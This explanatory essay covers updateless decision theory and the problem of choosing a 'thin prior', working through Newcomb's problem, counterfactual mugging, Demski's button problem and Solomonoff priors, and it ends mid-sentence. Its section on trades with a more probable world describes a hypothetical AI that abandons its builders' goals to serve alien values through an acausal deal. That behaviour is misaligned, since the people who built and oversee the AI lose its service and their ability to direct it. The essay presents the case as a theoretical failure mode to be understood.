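# Thin priors and the limits of updatelessness in decision theory

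## How does an updateless agent choose?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. In the standard account, the agent revises its beliefs in light of its evidence and then does whatever looks best. In updateless decision theory, which grew out of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2009, the agent first settles on a complete plan, which it judges by beliefs that take no account of the evidence, and then carries out the plan whatever it observes. Such an agent does well in some puzzles where others do badly, mostly those in which someone predicts what the agent will do. But its choices depend heavily on its starting beliefs. A *thin prior* would be a set of starting beliefs that leaves out the facts the agent must stay open about but still contains enough for the agent to predict the results of its plans. Nobody has yet given a satisfactory account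 of what it would contain.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to possible worlds before it takes account of its observations. The agent would usually revise those probabilities by *conditioning*, which means dropping every world that its observation rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does given each thing it might observe, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is dark, otherwise leave it".

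With these terms the two ways of choosing fit on two lines. An *updateful* agent that has observed $o$ picks the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_w P(w \mid o)\,U(w, a),$$

while an *updateless* agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(w, \pi)$$

and, on observing $o$, does whatever $\pi$ prescribes for $o$. Here $P(w)$ is the prior probability of world $w$, $P(w \mid o)$ is its probability after conditioning on $o$, and $U$ is the utility of how that world turns out, given the act or the policy.

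Most of the time the two rules lead to the same behaviour. Suppose it rains on 40 days in 100, and the morning sky is dark on 30 of those days and on 10 of the 60 dry ones. An agent loses one unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and four by getting soaked. Under a dark sky, an updateful agent puts the chance of rain at 0.75 and takes the umbrella, because the expected loss without it is 3 and the loss from carrying it is 1. Under a clear sky, the chance of rain is one in six and the expected loss without an umbrella is about 0.67, so the agent leaves it at home. The updateless agent compares the expected utilities of four policies in advance: always carrying it (−1), never carrying it (−1.6), carrying it only under a clear sky (−1.8) and carrying it only under a dark one (−0.8). It picks the last, so it behaves the same way as the updateful agent under either sky.

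The updateless and updateful agents agree because the updateless sum splits into one part for dark mornings and one for clear mornings, and each part is the updateful agent's own sum multiplied by the probability of that kind of morning. The updateless agent can maximise the parts separately, provided that what happens on dark mornings depends only on what it does on dark mornings. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that an agent choosing among policies can always behave as if it conditioned on everything it saw, whereas an agent that conditions cannot always imitate one that chooses policies. The two can choose differently when the outcome under one observation depends on what the agent *would have done* under another, a dependence that a good predictor creates.

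### Newcomb's problem, with closed and open boxes

The best-known puzzle about prediction is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state it with a predictor, often called Omega in the literature, that has been right in 99% of past cases. The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

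Two schools disagree about this case because they disagree about what an act brings about. Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about Omega's prediction. An agent that takes only the opaque box has good evidence that Omega predicted this, so its expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. An agent that takes both boxes has equally good evidence that the opaque box is empty, so its expected winnings are $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes only the opaque box.

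Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. Omega has already filled the boxes, so the agent's choice can't change their contents. Whatever probability $p$ the agent gives to the million being there, taking one box is worth $p$ × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the causal agent takes both.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses one formula for both evidential and causal decision theory, $\sum_w P(w : a)\,U(w)$. An evidential theorist reads $P(w : a)$ as the probability of $w$ given that the agent does $a$, and a causal theorist reads it as the probability that $w$ would come about if the agent were to do $a$. Both readings also apply to policies, with $\pi$ in place of $a$. The disagreement between the two schools is therefore separate from the question of updating. Newcomb's problem in its usual form is about that disagreement, since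 an ordinary evidential agent, which conditions on everything it sees, already takes just one box.

That changes when both boxes are transparent, a variant that Meacham takes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, Omega puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box *upon seeing it full*. This condition keeps the problem coherent, because if Omega had to predict what the agent will actually do, an agent could make every prediction false by resolving to take only the second box exactly when the million is missing. Meacham avoids the same difficulty by excluding such agents from the game.

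An agent that can see the million has nothing more to learn about it from its own act. The evidential agent's reason for leaving the $1,000 behind has gone, and it now joins the causal agent in taking both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Omega predicts this, of course, and 99 times in 100 an agent of this sort finds the second box empty. With two possible sights and two possible acts there are four policies, and if Omega is right 99% of the time about each, their expected winnings by the prior are these:

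| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | take both | $990,010 |
| take one box | take one box | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take one box | $10,010 |

The first figure is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, and the third is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000. An updateless agent follows the policy in the top row. It leaves the visible $1,000 when the other box is full and takes it when the other box is empty, which happens only if Omega mispredicts the agent.

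An updateless agent has to compare policies instead of acts, and it has to leave its observation out of the comparison. MacDermott and colleagues point out that comparing policies is not enough by itself. If an agent first conditions on seeing the million and then compares policies, it considers only worlds where the box is already full, and "take both" wins again.

Many philosophers think that an agent that does this has made a mistake. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than the alternative, though he accepts that the people who irrationally take one box mostly leave as millionaires. On this view Omega rewards irrationality, and the size of the reward is no argument for taking one box. Causal theorists have long said the same about the closed boxes. This reply is more awkward for evidential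 theorists, who like to ask causal theorists why they don't end up rich, because they face the same question when the boxes are open. Everyone in this dispute accepts the figures in the table, but they disagree about whether to assess an act by what it gains once the agent knows its situation or by the policy it belongs to.

Even someone who accepts that policies are what should be assessed must still decide how far a policy's influence reaches. In the causal model of MacDermott and colleagues, Omega's prediction depends on the agent's policy, so a causal agent that chose updatelessly would take one box in both versions. Meacham describes a predictor that made its prediction before the agent was born. A causal agent cannot influence that prediction even by binding itself, so it takes both of the closed boxes. Soares and Fallenstein therefore separate two ideas in updateless decision theory.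 The first is to choose a policy without updating. The second is to treat the policy as the output of an algorithm, so that everything that depends on that output varies with it, including a prediction made long ago. No one has a full formal account of the second idea. The worked examples below assume that Omega's prediction depends on the policy.

### Counterfactual mugging

The updateless agent usually gets a million dollars in the transparent-box problem, so its behaviour there is easy to accept. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the agent loses money. Omega announces that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. Omega is honest, the offer will never be repeated, and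 paying has no other effects.

By the prior, heads and tails have a probability of one half each, and the policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times \$10{,}000 - 0.5 \times \$100 = \$4{,}950.$$

The policy of refusing is worth $0, so the updateless agent pays. An agent that conditions on the coin having landed tails gives no weight to heads, so it values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, and it refuses. Evidential theory gives the same answer, because once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying is evidence only that it is $100 poorer. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* accordingly lists both evidential and causal theory as refusing. The agent can no longer maximise each part of the sum separately, as it could with the umbrella, because the payoff after heads depends on what it does after tails.

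*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a LessWrong post, pictures the updateless agent's decision as affecting both the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight. The agent learns which universe it is in when Omega arrives, but the weights in the sum remain those of the prior.

A symmetric version of the game avoids the objection that, once the coin has fallen tails, nobody will ever receive the $10,000. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it fallen the other way. An agent that pays ends with $9,900 every time, while one that refuses because the other side never happened ends with nothing. This is a good argument that counterfactual payments can matter to a sensible agent. It doesn't quite settle Nesov's case, where an agent that pays after tails is worse off than one that refuses, and can point only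 to what it would have received after heads.

### Wanting to bind one's later self

The case is uncomfortable because the updateful agent disagrees with its earlier self. If someone describes the game to it before the toss, it does the same calculation as the updateless agent and wants to be an agent that pays. After tails it wants to keep its $100, even though its values have not changed and it has made no calculation error. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this kind of conflict between desires over time *dynamic inconsistency*, and gives the everyday example of people who set an alarm and then snooze it repeatedly.

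An agent in this position can benefit from binding itself in advance. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and does not get it. After tails, paying then costs less than refusing, so the agent will pay, and Omega can predict that it will. Before the toss, such a contract would be worth any fee below $4,950. With the transparent boxes, both evidential and causal agents would likewise commit in advance to taking one box on seeing the million, since this would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010.

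Philosophers of choice often use "dynamically inconsistent" more narrowly, for an agent that makes a plan and then abandons it. A *sophisticated* agent avoids this because it foresees that it would refuse after tails, so it never plans to pay. But it would still buy the contract if offered it. Meacham's term *self-recommending* describes the problem better. A decision theory is self-recommending if, when an agent uses it to assess ways of deciding, it comes out among the best. Meacham shows that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is always self-recommending, even for agents that expect to keep their values and to revise their beliefs properly.

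Nesov rules out the contract by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed. An updateless agent does not need one, because it acts as it would have committed to act before the toss.

### Updateless agents still respond to evidence

Despite its name, an updateless agent responds to what it sees, because its policy takes observations as inputs. The agent with the umbrella looks at the sky, and the agent in front of the transparent boxes checks whether the million is there. But the probabilities an updateless agent uses to compare policies stay fixed.

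*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which introduced updateless decision theory, illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores well if it gave a high probability to the colour that appears. The agent looks for the function from past draws to predictions that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls might come out, and it never conditions on the draws. This function divides the number of red balls left by the total number left. So the agent states 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same probabilities that conditioning would give.

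Dai's AI knows its own source code and has a list of programs, each of which might describe its world. For each output it could give, the AI works out how those programs would run. Some of them don't depend on its output, so the AI can leave them out of the comparison without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others. That is why Bayesian reasoning reappears in the urn example. In counterfactual mugging, which Dai also writes out as a short program, the branch in which Omega pays does depend on the output, so the AI keeps it in the sum.

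This first version chose the best output for the one input the AI received. A follow-up in February 2010 replaced it with a search over mappings from inputs to outputs, and *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives the corrected rule as a formula. The algorithm computes the expected utility of every mapping before reading any input, stores the best one, and from then on only looks up the output for each input.

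### Where the idea came from

The idea of choosing by policy predates LessWrong. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) for making decisions by selecting an overall policy. However, Gauthier's agents must have committed themselves beforehand, which Nesov's victim had no chance to do.

Soares and Fallenstein next name Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), whose paper *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* was published in *Mind* in 2004. It is an odd ancestor of updatelessness because it reaches an opposing conclusion. In one of its cases, which Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth its size in utility, but if she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses ten units. Taking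 each piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends at 1 − 10 = −9. Eve would do far better if she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred. Arntzenius and colleagues agree, but they deny that her inability to bind herself is a failure of rationality, and they reject special norms for whole sequences of decisions. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, and that if each decision is rational, decision theory requires nothing more.

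Meacham replied to them in a paper that appeared as a preprint in May 2009 and in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010. He argues that a theory's bad results can't be excused by pointing out that agents with the power to bind themselves would escape them, because such agents face a different problem. Some rules spare Eve even without that power. One is his *committal decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what the best overall strategy prescribes, where "best" means best by the agent's *initial* probabilities and utilities. The agent needs no willpower or earlier promise. On 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published much the same idea in terms of programs, though his post did not yet use the name "updateless".

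Some of Meacham's readers asked him why anyone should act on old probabilities when better-informed ones are available. He answers that the question begs the question by assuming that acting reasonably means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs. This reply is fair, but he still needs to explain which old probabilities he means. In a footnote he lists three candidates without choosing between them: the first beliefs the agent actually had, the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence, and the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

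An updateless agent's decision depends on its prior. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a commenter introduced No-mega, a predictor that asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior probability is $p$ for meeting No-mega and $1 - p$ for meeting Omega. Paying is then worth $(1 - p)$ × $4,950 and refusing is worth $p$ × $10,000, so the updateless agent pays only if $p$ is below about 0.33. One participant replied that No-mega no longer matters once Omega has appeared. Another answered that this is updating, which the agent is not supposed to do. If its prior gives No-mega a probability of one half, the updateless agent refuses Omega, even if it has since become certain that it has met Omega. It also refuses if its prior already includes the fact that the coin falls tails, and it still follows the updateless rule in doing so. The rule requires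 a prior but doesn't specify how to choose one.

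## How does removing information change the choice, and when is too much removed?

An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging if its prior gives heads a probability above 1/101, since it stands to gain 100 times what it might lose. So an agent that refuses because its prior already contains the fact that the coin lands tails will pay once its designer removes that fact, even though its rule and goals stay the same. More generally, when something in its prior makes an updateless agent do badly, the designer can try leaving it out. This works surprisingly often, but it fails when the designer leaves out too much. A simple puzzle about a box with a button shows both outcomes.

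### The button problem

Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, a LessWrong post about what an AI should do for the person it helps, imagines an AI that starts with the first million digits of pi in memory. If Omega plays counterfactual mugging with it and uses one of those digits as the coin, the AI refuses to pay, because its prior already settles how the coin lands. A commenter replied that refusing is surely right, since the AI knows it would lose money. (The commenter was probably Rohin Shah, since Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, disagrees with the post in nearly the same words.) Demski granted that his example would not persuade anyone who thinks agents should generally refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. He offered another problem instead, in which the agent that knows too much ends up poorer in the actual world.

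An agent can press a button to get all or half of the money in a box. Omega put in $1,000 if it predicted that the agent would take half, and $10 if it predicted that the agent would take everything.

| | Omega predicted "half" | Omega predicted "all" |
|---|---|---|
| take half | $500 | $5 |
| take all | $1,000 | $10 |

In either column, taking everything pays twice as much as taking half. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same sort of reason. But Omega predicts well, so an agent that takes half usually leaves with $500, while one that takes everything usually leaves with $10.

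The trouble arises because Demski then specifies that Omega's algorithm is fairly simple and quick. It can predict an agent with more processing power than Omega has only because it uses a stronger logic or some similar trick. Since the algorithm is so simple, there is a short proof of exactly what it does, and the agent's prior includes a database of mathematics that contains this proof.

The agent knows how much is in the box before it starts to choose. It takes everything and gets $10. A theorem that the box holds $1,000 would have been false, because the agent would have compared $1,000 with $500 and taken the $1,000, and Omega would have foreseen this and put in $10. For an agent that simply takes the larger sum, the only theorem about the box's contents that can be true is that it holds $10.

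The agent observes nothing in this story, so an updateless agent has no observation to set aside and behaves like an updateful agent with the same prior. With the transparent boxes, the agent learned the prediction by looking, and an updateless agent could compare policies as if it had not looked. It can't do that here, because the prediction is already part of the prior it uses to compare policies.

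An agent can get into the same trouble without a database. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) discusses Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing time to run Omega's program and find out whether the million is there. Omega has less time but stronger axioms, so it can prove what the agent will do. An agent that runs the program before choosing takes both boxes, so Omega leaves the opaque one empty. A comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* groups this puzzle with the transparent boxes, because both require a way of deciding that deliberately ignores certain information.

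In the button problem, the agent's prior should leave out the proof. If it does, but still describes Omega as a good predictor, the agent expects about $500 from taking half and not much more than $10 from taking everything. So it takes half, and Omega has put in the $1,000 because it predicted this.

### Does the proof leave anything to decide?

The commenter objected to the set-up because Omega's act depends on the agent's, so a proof of what Omega does should also fix what the agent does. An agent that already has such a proof has nothing left to consider, so it seems odd to criticise its choice.

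Demski answered that the agent may not recognise the proof as a proof about itself, especially if Omega uses different axioms. The short proof shows only that Omega's program outputs "all". To conclude "I will take everything", the agent would also have to accept that Omega's axioms never lead to a false conclusion about the agent, and an agent with weaker axioms may be unable to prove that. In that case, the agent can know the prediction without knowing what it will do, and it can no longer treat the two as correlated.

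The correlation is lost because if the agent gives a probability of one to Omega having predicted "all", conditioning on any act leaves that probability at one. This is true even if the agent thinks Omega is right 99% of the time, and so is 99% sure that it will take everything. When it considers taking half, it supposes that Omega has made a mistake and that it would get half of $10, which is $5.

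The objection does hold for an agent that trusts Omega's axioms completely. Such an agent is certain that it will take everything, so it gives taking half a probability of zero. An evidential agent then can't assign a value to taking half, because it can't condition on an act it considers impossible. Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* discusses this difficulty for any act the agent is sure it won't perform. But this agent does no better than one that is unsure of its act, because neither can see that taking half would have been worth $500.

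The disagreement had narrowed by the end of the exchange. The commenter thought that an agent with the proof in its prior has lost its chance to influence Omega, while an agent without it could get the $500 if it had a good decision theory. Demski agreed about the first agent, but said the second could succeed only if the designer removed that one proof and still left enough structure in the prior for the agent to see how the problem plays out. He called this the problem of constructing a thin prior.

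### How much structure is enough?

Demski gives no formula for the button problem, but a simple one makes his condition more definite. Let $p$ be the probability, under the agent's prior, that Omega predicted "half" given that the agent takes half. Let $q$ be the probability that Omega predicted "half" given that the agent takes everything. Then the two acts are worth, in dollars,

$$V(\text{half}) = 500p + 5(1-p) = 495p + 5,$$

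$$V(\text{all}) = 1000q + 10(1-q) = 990q + 10,$$

and taking half is better when

$$p > 2q + \tfrac{1}{99}.$$

The agent therefore needs more than uncertainty about the prediction. Its prior has to make "half" more than twice as likely a prediction if it takes half as it would be if it takes everything. Three priors show what this requires:

| What the prior contains | $p$ | $q$ | Value of half | Value of all | What the agent receives |
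|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega predicts well, prediction left open | 0.99 | 0.01 | $495.05 | $19.90 | $500 |
| the proof that Omega predicted "all" | 0 | 0 | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| nothing about Omega predicting | 0.5 | 0.5 | $252.50 | $505 | $10 |

The last column assumes that Omega in fact predicts correctly. With either of the lower two priors, $p$ equals $q$, and taking everything is worth exactly double whenever the two are equal, whatever their common value. The agent in the bottom row has no idea what Omega predicted, so its designer has removed the harmful fact. But the designer has also removed the fact that Omega predicts, so as far as this agent can tell, a coin toss decided how much to put in the box.

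Both faulty priors cost the agent $490. The agent with the proof expects $10 and gets it, while the ignorant agent expects $505 and gets $10. *Coherent Care* calls a decision problem *calibrated* for an agent when the agent's expectations match what actually happens, and argues that it is unfair to judge a decision rule by its results when the agent has a false picture of its situation. On this view, the fault lies in the ignorant agent's prior rather than its decision rule. It is harder to excuse the agent with the proof this way, because everything in its database was true.

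The formula also covers priors between the extremes in the middle and bottom rows. Suppose the prior gives weight $w$ to Omega being a 99% accurate predictor, and the remaining weight to a coin toss having decided whether the box was filled. Then $p$ is $0.5 + 0.49w$ and $q$ is $0.5 - 0.49w$, and the agent takes half only if $w$ is above about 0.35. The agent can seriously doubt that Omega predicts anything and still do well, but if $w$ falls below that threshold, it takes everything.

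An agent can be much closer to certainty about the contents of the box and still take half. Suppose the prior again gives weight $w$ to the accurate predictor, but gives the rest to the box holding $10 whatever the agent does. Now $p$ is $0.99w$ and $q$ is $0.01w$, and the agent takes half as long as $w$ is above about 0.0104. An agent that is 98% sure of the $10 still takes half, because by its own estimate this is worth about $14.80 and taking everything is worth about $10.20. It gives up a probable $5 for a small chance of several hundred. If the rest of the prior instead goes to the box holding $1,000 regardless, the agent takes everything once that belief has a weight of about 0.49. So an agent that strongly suspects it will find $10 can still choose well, but an agent that has a proof of it can't.

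### What an agent loses by knowing too little

Demski draws a general claim from the exchange. One can more or less solve any decision problem by making the agent sufficiently updateless. But an agent made *too* updateless behaves in absurd ways, because it lacks the structure to understand what its policies lead to. The bottom row of the table is a mild example of this. (An agent with a very broad prior may also behave absurdly because it gives weight to strange worlds, which is a different fault.)

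The optimistic half of the claim covers some odd cases, including one from Demski's 2017 post. A creator who wants flowers planted builds an agent with arbitrary goals, reads its code, and runs it only if it would predictably plant flowers. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the agent, and planting reduces that to 9. If the agent's prior contains the fact that it exists, not planting is worth 10 and planting is worth 9, so it would not plant, and the creator never runs it. If its prior leaves its existence open but includes the creator's check, planting is still worth 9 but not planting is worth 0, so it would plant, and the creator runs it.

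In this case the designer has to leave out the agent's knowledge that it exists, which most people would consider the safest thing an agent could know. Demski notes that it would seem very reasonable to give an agent axioms about itself, or sense data, from which it could infer that it exists, but that this would spoil the solution. Removing information about the creator's check as well would also spoil it, because an agent that thinks it has an even chance of existing whatever it does values planting at 4.5 and not planting at 5.

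Removing too much information can also make an agent refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent that is unsure about the coin will still refuse if it doesn't know that Omega's $10,000 depends on whether it would pay. Under that agent's prior, a policy of paying loses $100 half the time and gains nothing.

Demski qualified his claim with "more or less," and in 2017 he was fairly sure of one exception, a puzzle called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it while trying out acts at random, so crossing on purpose is safe. The agent nevertheless finds an argument that crossing would be a disaster, and accepts it. Having the agent choose its policy from an earlier, more ignorant state only delays this, because it eventually finds the argument anyway.

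Needing a suitable prior also puts updateless decision theory at a disadvantage, since causal and evidential agents need only their current beliefs (and, for the causal agent, some causal information). *Coherent Care*, which is broadly sympathetic to updatelessness, calls this a real drawback and says that supporters of the theory have to answer questions such as which mathematical truths the prior should contain. The button problem makes that question harder to answer, since a designer who fills a database with true theorems would not normally consider any of them dangerous.

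Updateless decision theory in its pure form has the agent pick a policy from maximal ignorance, so the agent doesn't have to decide how much to forget. Nesov remarks that in practice, an agent that knows too little can't compute the best policy, or even write it down in a meaningful way.

The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of observations. With one yes-or-no observation and two possible acts there are four policies, as with the transparent boxes. With five such observations there are 32 things the agent might see, and so $2^{32}$ policies, or about 4.3 billion. With ten, the number of policies has 309 digits. An agent that knows roughly what sort of world it lives in can ignore nearly all of them, because most combinations of observations never occur or make no difference. If it has forgotten this, it has no grounds for ignoring any. *Policy Alignment* raises a similar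 difficulty for an AI whose evidence is a large stream of data, and suggests that the AI would have to search among compact descriptions of policies. This would shorten the search, but the agent would still have to know enough to tell which descriptions are good.

Nesov adds that the agent may lose its goals along with the information. An agent that wants dollars has to know what dollars are, or have a more abstract version of its goal that still makes sense without that knowledge. If its prior contains nothing about money, boxes or buttons, it has no reason to prefer one policy to another in the button problem, so calling its choice optimal would be meaningless.

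So an agent has to forget less than everything, and someone must decide how much. Nesov thinks of this as choosing whom to follow. An agent that forgets something becomes a different, more ignorant agent, and acting on the policy it would have chosen in ignorance is like following that other agent's decision. It should choose whom to follow by considering what the other agent is like, not by looking at the resulting policy, because an agent that looked first and followed only policies it approved of would refuse to pay after tails, just as an updateful agent does.

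An agent whose prior already contains a harmful fact may not make this choice well. Suppose someone offers the agent in the button problem a pill that will make it forget the proof. By its present prior, the box holds $10 whether or not it takes the pill, but after taking the pill it would press the button for half and get $5. It expects to do better by keeping its memory, so it declines. Because the agent judges everything by a prior that includes the harmful fact, it has no reason to want the fact removed, and the designer has to deal with the problem beforehand.

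Too little knowledge is sometimes easier to repair. If the prior gives some weight to Omega being a predictor, the agent can have a policy of taking half if it sees a long record of correct predictions. But it will only have that policy if its prior connects the record with how Omega fills the box. Experience can supply much of what a thin prior leaves out if the agent starts with some idea of what that experience is evidence for.

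### Answers and links

A commenter on LessWrong described a case with no predictor. One of two envelopes contains $100, and opening the other costs $10,000. A long computation determines which is which, and the agent may open either envelope or neither.

Suppose the agent's prior contains the statement that the $100 is in whichever envelope the computation names, but not the result of the computation. Opening an envelope at random is worth

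$$0.5 \times \$100 - 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = -\$4{,}950.$$

The policy of running the computation and opening the envelope it indicates is worth $100. The agent follows this policy if it has time for the computation and otherwise leaves the envelopes alone. The commenter argued that ordinary updateless reasoning handles this case on its own, because the result of the computation is another input to the policy, like the colours drawn from Dai's urn.

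If we remove the statement that connects the envelopes with the computation, the agent can still run the computation and get the result "left". But under its prior, this result has no bearing on where the money is, so opening the left envelope is still worth −$4,950. The agent abstains and misses a safe $100.

A weak connection barely helps, because the possible loss is so large. If the agent is 99% confident that the computation gives the right envelope, opening it is worth $99 − $100, or −$1, so the agent still abstains. It opens the envelope only if its confidence is above 100/101. In the button problem, an agent that thinks Omega is equally accurate about both acts takes half if it believes that accuracy is above about 67%. In Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000, just over 50% is enough. To judge whether a prior contains enough structure, a designer would have to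 know what the agent could win and lose.

The envelopes help distinguish two kinds of information that a designer might remove. One is an *answer*, such as the output of the computation or Omega's prediction. The other is a *link*, a fact about what depends on what, such as the connection between the computation and the envelopes or between Omega's prediction and the agent's act. An agent that lacks the answer has several possibilities open, and its policy can respond to them or influence them. But if it lacks the link, it can't tell that one thing matters to another, so learning the answer later doesn't help.

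The answer doesn't need to be removed in the envelope case either. Nobody filled the envelopes by predicting the agent, so if its prior already contained "left", the agent would open the left envelope and gain $100. Including an answer in the prior does harm when the answer depends on the policy the agent is about to choose, as Omega's prediction does, or when it rules out a possibility that the policy would have affected, as learning that the coin landed tails does. Most facts do neither, so an agent gains nothing from not knowing them.

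The distinction is useful, but it doesn't sort all facts into ones to use and ones to ignore. In a comment on Demski's 2017 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent in counterfactual mugging could commit to ignoring the coin's result. Demski accepted this for that case but doubted that information in general divides so neatly. He preferred to ask how the agent wants its action to depend on each piece of information, which is what a policy specifies.

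An agent may need to use a fact that its prior should leave out. Suppose a distant digit of pi serves as Omega's coin and also determines which envelope holds $100. If the agent's prior includes the digit, and the digit means tails, the agent opens the right envelope but refuses to pay Omega, and its policy is worth $100. If the designer makes the agent ignore the digit, it pays Omega and leaves the envelopes alone. That policy is worth $4,950 under a prior that treats the digit as a fair coin. Under the same prior, the best policy is to pay Omega after tails and open the envelope the digit indicates, which is worth $5,050. An agent can follow this policy only if the digit is missing from its prior but available to its policy as an input. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, accordingly wants a thin prior to cover the consequences of policies and also to let the agent learn from computations.

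A designer may still find it hard to remove the answer and keep the link, because the agent may be able to get both from the same source. In the button problem, the natural way for the agent to know that Omega predicts it is to know Omega's algorithm. But that algorithm is simple and quick, and the agent has more processing power than Omega. If the designer deletes the proof but leaves the description of the algorithm, the agent can run the algorithm and learn the answer before it presses the button. If the designer deletes the description too, the agent may no longer know that Omega predicts it. To get its $500, the agent must understand what Omega's program does and choose its policy before working out the program's output.

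## What happens when the prior gives weight to very strange worlds?

Since an updateless agent can learn from experience only what its prior allows for, a designer who doesn't know what the agent will encounter might include as many worlds as possible in the prior. An updateful agent soon discards the worlds that don't fit what it sees, but an updateless agent keeps them all. It may correctly predict what each policy leads to in each world and still behave absurdly on Earth, because worlds that nobody on Earth has reason to believe in count for more in its expected utility calculation than Earth does.

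### Solomonoff's prior

The best-known broad prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's general method of prediction, which represents each possible world as a computer program that prints the agent's observations. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of its weight. Every world a computer could simulate gets some weight. Supporters see this as an exact form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. "Simple" here means only that the program is short, and a short program can produce a world very unlike ours.

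Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes two well-known problems with the Solomonoff prior. The weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length, and no computer can calculate the weights exactly. One response to the first problem is that different Solomonoff priors converge as more data come in.

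That response doesn't help an updateless agent. Suppose that changing the language makes one world's program 20 bits shorter and leaves another's unchanged. This multiplies the first world's weight relative to the second by about a million. An updateful agent can make up for this with 20 observations that are each twice as likely in the second world. An updateless agent keeps comparing policies by its original weights, so an arbitrary choice of programming language may permanently settle a decision that affects both worlds.

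### Trades with a more probable world

Demski gave an early example in *Policy Alignment*, under the heading "Too Updateless". An AI reasons updatelessly from Solomonoff's prior, with no information specific to our world. Another world, inhabited by Omegas, has a higher prior probability than ours. The Omegas want the AI to pursue alien values in most universes, including Earth, and in exchange they will pursue the AI's goal in their own world.

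Demski gives no numbers, but an example shows why the AI would agree. Suppose the program for the Omegas' world is ten bits shorter than the program for ours, and fully achieving the goal is worth the same in both worlds. Then for each unit of expected utility the AI gives up on Earth, it gains 1,024 elsewhere. It therefore takes the deal and works for aliens instead of pursuing the goals of the people on Earth who built it.

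The AI understands the deal and is right about what its policy leads to. The deal has the same form as counterfactual mugging, so someone who approves of paying there can't object to the alien trade just because the benefits go to a world that isn't actual. They have to object to the weights the prior gives to the worlds. Most people would give a fair coin even odds before the toss, but a difference of ten bits in program length is a poor reason to care a thousand times as much about one world as about another.

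Demski found it quite plausible that Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to some weird worlds than to ours, and that some of them might include a bargain of this kind, though he didn't think this exact scenario especially probable.

### Lizard World

Discussions of updateless decision theory usually assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the puzzle. In the LessWrong thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a participant pointed out that a real agent would presumably use some broad prior, and that it would pay Omega only because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers, such as the No-mega who rewards agents for refusing to pay.

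Another participant replied that a thought experiment tests one feature of a theory, and that if anti-muggers interfere with that test, one should change the experiment to exclude them. This fairly describes what thought experiments are for, but it doesn't tell us what a real agent would do. The person who started the thread answered that an agent that updates on having met Omega might as well update on the coin too.

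Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) discusses the same difficulty. He says that a more realistic agent has existed for some time, has learned a fair amount about the world, and has good evidence that it now faces counterfactual mugging. To conclude that an updateless agent will pay, one must also assume that nothing else in its prior would change its decision. He thinks this is a large assumption, and Lizard World shows how it can fail.

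In his example, the agent's prior gives even odds to its ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. On Earth, Omega offers the usual game, where paying is worth $4,950 in expectation. Demski doesn't say how large the lizards' reward is, so call it $R$ (the arithmetic that follows is an illustration and isn't his). A policy of paying is worth

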